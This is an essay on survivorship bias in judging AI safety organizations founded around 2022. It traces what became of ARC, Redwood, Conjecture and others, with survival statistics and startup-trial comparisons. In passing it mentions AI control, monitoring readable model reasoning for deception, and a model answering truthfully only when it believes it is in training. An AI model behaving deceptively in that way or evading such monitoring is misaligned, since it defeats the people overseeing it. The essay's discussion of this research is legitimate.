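People who correct for survivorship bias can easily give closed organizations too much credit. An idea should count only for the difference it made, and Conjecture's sparse autoencoder report probably brought later work forward by a few months at most. People also hear mainly about the ideas that spread. Denrell and Kovacs (2008), in *Selective Sampling of Empirical Settings in Organizational Studies*, noted that researchers usually study widely adopted practices because more data are available about them. Similarly, a list of famous methods traced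 back to small projects that have ended will omit the methods that a few people tried and forgot, so it will make closed organizations look like better sources of ideas than they were.

### Harms that leave no record

Harm is even easier to miss than benefit. The hedge fund Long-Term Capital Management earned its investors 32.4% a year between March 1994 and October 1997, according to the investor David Swensen, quoted in A Wealth of Common Sense's *Survivorship Bias Explained* (2016). The fund then collapsed and nearly brought down the world's financial system. A leading hedge fund database's record of the fund ends in October 1997, nearly a year before the collapse, so it includes only the good years.

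An AI safety organization can do harm by helping others build dangerous systems sooner, by giving governments bad advice or by employing people who would have done better work elsewhere. Conjecture restricted its publications because of the risk of speeding up dangerous systems. Little of this harm would appear in public records. A laboratory may not disclose that a safety paper helped it improve a model, and an official who stops listening to the field after one poor meeting is unlikely to say so publicly.

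If the 14 closed groups had done harm, averaging −3 each instead of 2, the mean for all 20 would be 0.9. Survivors can do harm too. A hidden harm of −50 from one survivor would reduce the original mean from 4.4 to 1.9, and the formula would not correct for this, because S itself would be wrong. Forgotten ideas and hidden harms bias the estimate in opposite directions. There is no general reason to think they cancel out, so each needs its own evidence.

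### When a few winners produce most of the value

Donors who look for rare, very large successes can reply that most of this doesn't matter. If one organization in 100 produces work worth 1,000 and the rest produce work worth 1 each, the winner accounts for 91% of the total. Someone who studied only the winner would know nearly everything about what the group achieved. This argument is right for judging what a group contributed, as in the 2023 dispute over Conjecture's research.

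A donor cannot judge from one success whether to fund the next attempt, because that depends on how often attempts succeed. If a winner is worth 1,000 and every other attempt is worth 1, the average attempt is worth about 11 when one in 100 wins, but only about 1.1 when one in 10,000 does. A donor who looks only at the winner cannot distinguish these cases.

Studying winners is also a poor way to learn how to become one. Suppose 1,000 organizations produce ten great successes, and nine of the ten had founders who ignored expert advice. If 950 of the 1,000 founders ignored advice, their success rate was 0.95%, compared with 2% for the 50 who listened. Founders who ignored advice would then be about half as likely to succeed, even though they made up nearly all the winners.

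The winners may not be the best organizations either. Denrell, Liu and Le Mens showed that when luck plays a large part and its effects last, competition can at first make superior organizations more common and later make them rarer. The effects of luck can easily last in AI safety. An early grant pays for staff, the staff write papers, and the papers help win the next grant, so one of two equally good groups can end up far ahead because it applied in a better month.

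A small group of organizations, like Refine's group of five participants, can easily contain no great success by chance. If each organization has a 1% chance of changing the field, there is an 82% chance that none of 20 will (0.99²⁰ ≈ 0.82), so their all failing to do so is weak evidence that founding them was a mistake.

Venture investors can concentrate on winners partly because they can lose no more than they invest in a failed company. Donors to AI safety lack that protection. A group with a $500,000 grant could do far more than $500,000 of damage if it gave a reckless developer a useful idea or turned a government against regulation. If rare disasters can be as large as rare successes, donors need to look for both among forgotten organizations.

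## What became of the organizations active in August 2022

Following a cohort requires a list made before the outcomes were known. *(My understanding of) What Everyone in Technical Alignment is Doing and Why* (Larsen and Lifland, 2022) described 24 organizations, academic groups and research projects in August 2022. Thomas Larsen was training at SERI MATS at the time, and Eli Lifland had worked at Ought. They spent about 75 hours on the list and recorded the starting date, number of people and research agenda for most groups. They last updated it on 9 October 2022, a month before FTX collapsed, so they did not know which groups were about to lose funding.

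### Eight young organizations

Eight of the 24 entries are organizations that started or went public in 2021 or 2022.

| Organization | Start | Work in 2022 | Latest known work | Status | A contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alignment Research Center (ARC) | April 2021 | Finding out what an AI believes; testing models for dangerous abilities | Mechanistic explanations of networks | Active, August 2026 | Its testing team became METR |
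| Anthropic | May 2021 | Interpretability; helpful, honest and harmless models | The same, plus commercial models | Active, December 2026 | Sparse autoencoders on a commercial model |
| Redwood Research | 2021 | Adversarial training; interpretability | AI control | Active in 2025 | Early work on AI control |
| Aligned AI | February 2022 | Concept extrapolation | The same, plus business tools (2023) | Unknown since 2023 | The CoinRun result |
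| Center for AI Safety | March 2022 | Research and recruitment among machine learning researchers | The same, plus public advocacy | Active in 2025 | The 2023 statement on extinction risk |
| Conjecture | Announced April 2022 | Interpretability; theory of language models | None | Closed in 2026 | The sparse autoencoder report |
| FAR AI | Announced July 2022 | Engineers for other people's projects | Its own research, and events | Active in 2025 | Attacks on a superhuman Go program |
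| Encultured AI | Announced August 2022 | Video game for testing AI | Healthcare service | Operating outside AI safety | A published design for the test |

ARC and Anthropic were clearly active in the second half of 2026. The latest firm evidence of activity at Redwood, the Center for AI Safety and FAR AI is from 2025, but all three probably still exist, because well-known nonprofits seldom close without an announcement.

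### Groups missing from the list

Apart Research, founded in 2022, is on McAleese's list from that year but not on this one. His list has nine organizations founded in 2021 or 2022, including all eight in the table. Multiplying the two counts and dividing by their overlap, as biologists do to estimate animal populations, gives (8 × 9) / 8 = 9, which would suggest that no organizations are missing from both lists. This estimate assumes that the lists are independent, but McAleese, Larsen and Lifland all followed the same small community, so both lists would omit a group that nobody there discussed.

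Larsen and Lifland acknowledged some of the gaps. They covered only a few academics, and they left out groups they knew too little about or did not know were working on existential risk. They also covered only technical work, which excluded lobbying groups.

The list leaves out any organization that closed before August 2022. It is also too early to include Orthogonal and the Center for AI Policy, which both started in 2023. Larsen, one of the two people who made the list, co-founded the Center for AI Policy, according to the Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Show, a podcast that interviewed him. The center closed within about two years.

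Some entries are recent projects rather than organizations, such as Steven Byrnes's research on AI that learns like a brain, and Team Shard, a group of four to six people who studied how training gives a system its values. A count of organizations would miss such projects, even if they were influential. For example, Tamera Lanham spent the summer of 2022 on a plan to have language models reason in plain English, so that an overseer could read the reasoning and look for deception. Larsen warned that reinforcement learning might push a model towards reasoning that people could not read. Developers now widely use Lanham's approach to monitor their models, and they share Larsen's concern. Other people were already working on the idea in 2022, so her project may have made little difference.

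### What Larsen and Lifland expected

Larsen and Lifland's opinions of most agendas show how accurately informed observers could identify good ones at the time. They were enthusiastic about much of Conjecture's work. Both liked Refine, the incubator for new agendas, and were very excited about janus's work on language models as simulators. A few months later, Refine's organizer rated the incubator zero out of five, and janus left the company.

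Larsen was less hopeful about Anthropic's interpretability research. He expected networks to become harder to interpret as they grew, though he thought Anthropic's team was probably in the best position to find a better approach. He did not see how Encultured's game would help, because he thought the most serious problems would appear only once an AI was already powerful enough to take control.

Lifland and Larsen disagreed about ARC's plan to test language models for dangerous abilities. Lifland was very excited about it, but Larsen thought there was about a 70% chance that AI would improve too abruptly for such tests to help. Neither discussed AI control, which Redwood is now best known for, because Redwood had not yet started working on it.

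Two careful observers who had spent 75 hours studying these groups liked several projects that soon ended and had doubts about some that became important. Their opinions were not forecasts of which groups would last, but a donor in 2022 would probably not have done much better.

### How the survivors changed

Redwood changed its research subject twice. In 2022 it worked on adversarial training, which means searching for inputs that make a model misbehave and then training the model on them. For practice, Redwood tried to make a language model continue stories without anyone in them getting hurt. Larsen worried that this would only move the problem to another part of the model, where a powerful system could exploit even a failure rate of one in a trillion. Redwood also did interpretability research, hoping to understand a few behaviours of small models completely. From 2023 it concentrated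 on AI control, the study of how to use an AI system safely even if it is working against its users. Redwood remained a nonprofit with the same purpose.

ARC had three researchers in 2022 and two quite different projects. Its founder, Paul Christiano, was working on a problem called eliciting latent knowledge. In this problem, one AI predicts what will happen in the world and acts on its predictions, and people want a second model, the reporter, to tell them what the first one believes. A reporter trained on questions that people can answer themselves could get them all right by predicting what a person would say, and it would then be wrong whenever people were wrong. ARC wanted a training method that would produce an honest reporter.

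Beth Barnes led ARC's other project, a set of tests of whether a language model could gain power if it tried. Developers could use the results to decide whether it was safe to train a larger model. In December 2023 her team announced it was leaving ARC to become METR, an independent nonprofit. METR's estimates of the length of tasks AI agents can complete are now among the best-known measures of AI progress.

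A few months later, Christiano left ARC to become head of safety at the US government's AI Safety Institute. ARC had lost its founder and one of its two projects, but it continued its theoretical work. *My Trip to the Alignment Research Center* (eregis, 2025) described a two-week visit to ARC, which was known for being unusually abstract. Christiano returned as executive director in August 2026.

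In *Returning to ARC* (2026), Christiano explained that ARC now plans to explain mechanically why a network behaves as it does in training, use the explanation to predict its behaviour elsewhere, and then train it to avoid any predicted bad behaviour. He compared this to physics, where if simulated billiard balls keep gathering on one side of a table, physicists can eventually work out why from the way the balls move. With a large language model, he said, people can only run it and see how often it gets the right answer.

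The plan assumes that every regular pattern in a computation has an explanation, which Christiano thinks is very likely. It also assumes that finding the explanation is not much harder than training the network was, which he thinks is less than 50% likely. He gives ARC about a 10% chance of achieving its most ambitious goals before AI surpasses human researchers. He estimates that its work over the next few years could reduce the risk of an AI takeover from, for example, 20% to 19.6%. If the plan is going to fail, he thinks there is a significant chance that ARC will know within 6 to 12 months.

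An explanation of this kind could show that a model gives truthful answers only when it classifies its input as training. This is close to what ARC wanted from an honest reporter in 2022, so ARC has changed its method more than its aim.

The other three survivors broadened their work. Anthropic has become a large commercial developer. It still studies interpretability but no longer aims to explain a network completely. The Center for AI Safety began by writing papers, building benchmarks and running competitions to interest machine learning researchers in extinction risk. It then started addressing the public too, and an associated fund lobbies politicians. FAR AI started by lending engineers to outside researchers whose ideas were too small for the big organizations, and later did more research of its own. In an early project, its researchers and their collaborators trained a program that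 could reliably beat KataGo, one of the strongest Go programs, though human amateurs could beat the new program.

### Did the survivors pivot less?

Of the eight organizations, Redwood, Conjecture and Encultured clearly dropped their first research subject. Redwood is one of the five still working on AI safety, while Conjecture and Encultured are among the three that are not. This is weak evidence that organizations last longer if they keep to their original plan. If the three pivots were distributed at random among the eight organizations, at least two would fall in the group no longer working on AI safety 29% of the time. The comparison is also partly circular, because Encultured left the field by pivoting. Without Encultured, one of the five organizations still in the field pivoted, as did one of the two that are not.

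Time has the opposite effect, because organizations that last longer have more time to change their agendas. If every organization had a 30% chance of changing its agenda each year, whatever its prospects, one that lasted five years would change it 1.5 times on average, and one that closed after two years would change it 0.6 times. Survivors would then have pivoted more than the rest even though pivoting did not help them.

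An organization needs funding both to survive and to try a new direction. But starting size alone does not explain which organizations survived. In 2022 Conjecture had about 20 full-time staff, more than Redwood with 12 to 15 researchers or ARC with three. Conjecture also had enough money to spend about three years on a second agenda, cognitive emulation. Redwood's changes were smaller in one respect, because it did not have to turn each new subject into something customers would buy.

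Comparing budgets would not establish whether money helps groups survive, because donors give more to groups they expect to do well. A large budget may therefore be a sign of good work as well as a cause of survival. The evidence fits the view that more money lets a group make further attempts, but it does not show that Conjecture would have succeeded on a third.

### Survival, first agenda and course-setting

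An organization can survive without influencing anyone, or influence the field after dropping its original plan. These outcomes need separate counts.

| Outcome | Yes | No | Unclear |
|---|---|---|---|
| Still operating | 6 | Conjecture | Aligned AI |
| Kept its first agenda, at least broadly | Anthropic, ARC, Center for AI Safety, FAR AI | Redwood, Conjecture, Encultured | Aligned AI |
| Helped set the field's course | Anthropic, ARC, Redwood | Aligned AI, Conjecture, Encultured, FAR AI | Center for AI Safety |

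The last row requires the most judgment. Christiano divides most current alignment research into studying how training shapes a model's behaviour, building monitoring and control mechanisms, and trying to detect misalignment through tests and interpretability. Redwood did early work on control, ARC's former team on tests and Anthropic on interpretability. But Christiano does not say who started each kind of research, and older laboratories worked on all three. Chris Olah's interpretability research, for example, began before Anthropic existed.

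The Center for AI Safety could also count. Its statement on extinction risk affected what politicians and journalists discussed, but had less obvious influence on researchers' methods. Conjecture's sparse autoencoder report probably sped up research that was already under way, so it does not count.

With three successes out of eight, the rate is 37.5%. So few cases say little about the chances of similar organizations. Wilson's formula gives a range for the underlying rate:

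(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

Here p is the observed rate, n is the number of organizations, and z = 1.96 for a 95% interval. With p = 0.375 and n = 8, the data are compatible with a success rate anywhere from 14% to 69%. Counting the Center for AI Safety as a success would raise the observed rate to 50%, a change smaller than the width of the interval.

The true uncertainty is even greater, because the formula is meant for a random sample of similar organizations with independent outcomes. These eight were the best-known newcomers, which probably makes the rate too high. They also shared donors and recruits, so one event, such as the collapse of FTX, could harm several of them at once.

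How closely an organization kept to its original plan is a poor measure of its influence. Redwood helped set the field's direction only after dropping its first agenda, while FAR AI kept much of its plan and had less effect on the field. The three influential organizations were not all led by newcomers, since Anthropic's founders and Christiano had worked at OpenAI, where Christiano led the language model alignment team.

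### Averages with and without Anthropic

Anthropic is so much larger than the others that including or excluding it can determine the result of a comparison. Based on the midpoints of Larsen and Lifland's estimates, the eight organizations averaged 12 staff in 2022, or 9 without Anthropic. The median was about 9 either way. The estimates are rough and mix counts of technical staff, researchers and full-time employees.

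The difference in money is far greater. In March 2024 FTX's administrators sold about two-thirds of its shares in Anthropic for about $884 million. Spread over the eight organizations, the proceeds would average about $110 million each, or 11 times what Conjecture is known to have raised. None of the other seven had close to $110 million to spend, so this average does not describe a typical newcomer.

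Counts are less sensitive to Anthropic's inclusion, because it can add only one success. Removing it lowers the confirmed survival rate from six out of eight (75%) to five out of seven (71%). The course-setting rate falls from three out of eight (37.5%) to two out of seven (29%), with an interval of 8% to 64%.

Any estimate of what the new organizations did as a group should include Anthropic, but the figures without it are more useful to someone deciding whether to start a ten-person research group.

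### Survival rates of ordinary businesses

New businesses often close within five years. In the United Kingdom, 38.4% of those started in 2019 survived five years (Office for National Statistics, 2025, *Business demography, UK: 2024*). American businesses last longer. The Bureau of Labor Statistics found that 55.3% of business establishments opened in March 2013 were still operating after four years and 50.6% after five. In professional, scientific and technical services, the closest category to a research group, the figures were 51.6% and 46.3%. Of American firms founded in March 2019, 51.6% lasted five years (Rim, 2025, *Half of new US companies disappear within 5 years*). Firms founded in 2018 and 2019 had the highest five-year survival on record, possibly because of government support during the pandemic.

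A little over four years after August 2022, six of the eight organizations were still operating, or seven if Aligned AI was. That is higher than the 55.3% survival rate for American businesses, but it is only weak evidence that AI safety organizations last longer than other businesses. At that rate, six or more of eight businesses would survive 23% of the time, and seven or more would survive about 7% of the time.

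The comparison also favours the AI safety organizations because ARC, Anthropic and Redwood had already survived most or all of their first year, when closure is most likely, by the time Larsen and Lifland made the list. In the American data, 20.4% of establishments closed in their first year, and those that survived it had about a 64% chance (50.6 / 79.6) of reaching five years.

The official American and British figures also count different things. The American figures count establishments, or individual places of business, so a company that closes one office can add a closure. Only about 30% of new British businesses in 2024 had two or more employees, and many of the rest were one-person firms. In the British figures, a business is alive if it has any employees or revenue in the year, regardless of what it sells. Encultured is a survivor by that standard.

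### A trial with 116 startups

Survival rates don't show whether founders were right to close or change direction. *A Scientific Approach to Entrepreneurial Decision Making* (2020), by Arnaldo Camuffo and co-authors, studied this directly in a randomized trial with 116 Italian startups. All the founders attended ten training sessions on getting market feedback and judging whether an idea was feasible. The researchers also taught 59 of the startups to work like scientists, by developing a theory of why their idea should succeed, then deriving hypotheses from it and testing them rigorously. The other 57 followed their own intuitions. The researchers then collected data 16 times over about a year.

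The startups with scientific training performed better and were more likely to pivot to a different idea, but they were not more likely to drop out in the early stages. One of the researchers wrote in Leaderonomics' *Is There a Scientific Formula For Start-up Success?* that these startups also earned more revenue and were more likely to "exit or pivot" from bad ideas. Both accounts can be right, because an increase in pivots alone would raise the combined total of exits and pivots.

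Better testing can lead founders to abandon more ideas or fewer, depending on how many of the ideas are bad. Suppose founders who rely on intuition judge 60% of both good and bad ideas correctly, and founders who test carefully judge 90% correctly. If 80 of 100 ideas are bad, the intuitive founders will drop 56 (48 bad and 8 good) and the careful founders will drop 74 (72 bad and 2 good). If 80 are good instead, the intuitive founders will drop 44 and the careful founders 26. The first case is probably more realistic, because most new businesses fail.

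Camuffo, Gambardella and colleagues (2024) repeated the experiment with 759 firms in four trials, reported in *A scientific approach to entrepreneurial decision‐making*. Unlike in the first trial, the training made founders more likely to abandon their ideas. It also seemed to lead them to make a few radical pivots, rather than none or many. The revenue benefit found in the first trial held up in the larger sample. Messinese, a co-author, reported in his thesis that trained founders in Italy and Britain earned more revenue and pivoted fewer times before they either committed to an idea or gave it up.

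These trials are a reason not to treat every pivot as a failure. Conjecture's leaders behaved much like the trained founders when they wrote their critical retrospective in November 2022. By the same standard, they should have said in advance what would show that cognitive emulation was failing, but they published no such test.

Research groups also get slower and less reliable feedback than startups. A founder can find out within weeks whether customers will pay. The sparse autoencoder report looked inconclusive to its authors and became influential only after they had left Conjecture. A group that abandons every idea without quick results would drop some of its best ones. Christiano's 6 to 12 months is more realistic for a theoretical project, but he has the advantage of a specific technical claim that ARC can test.
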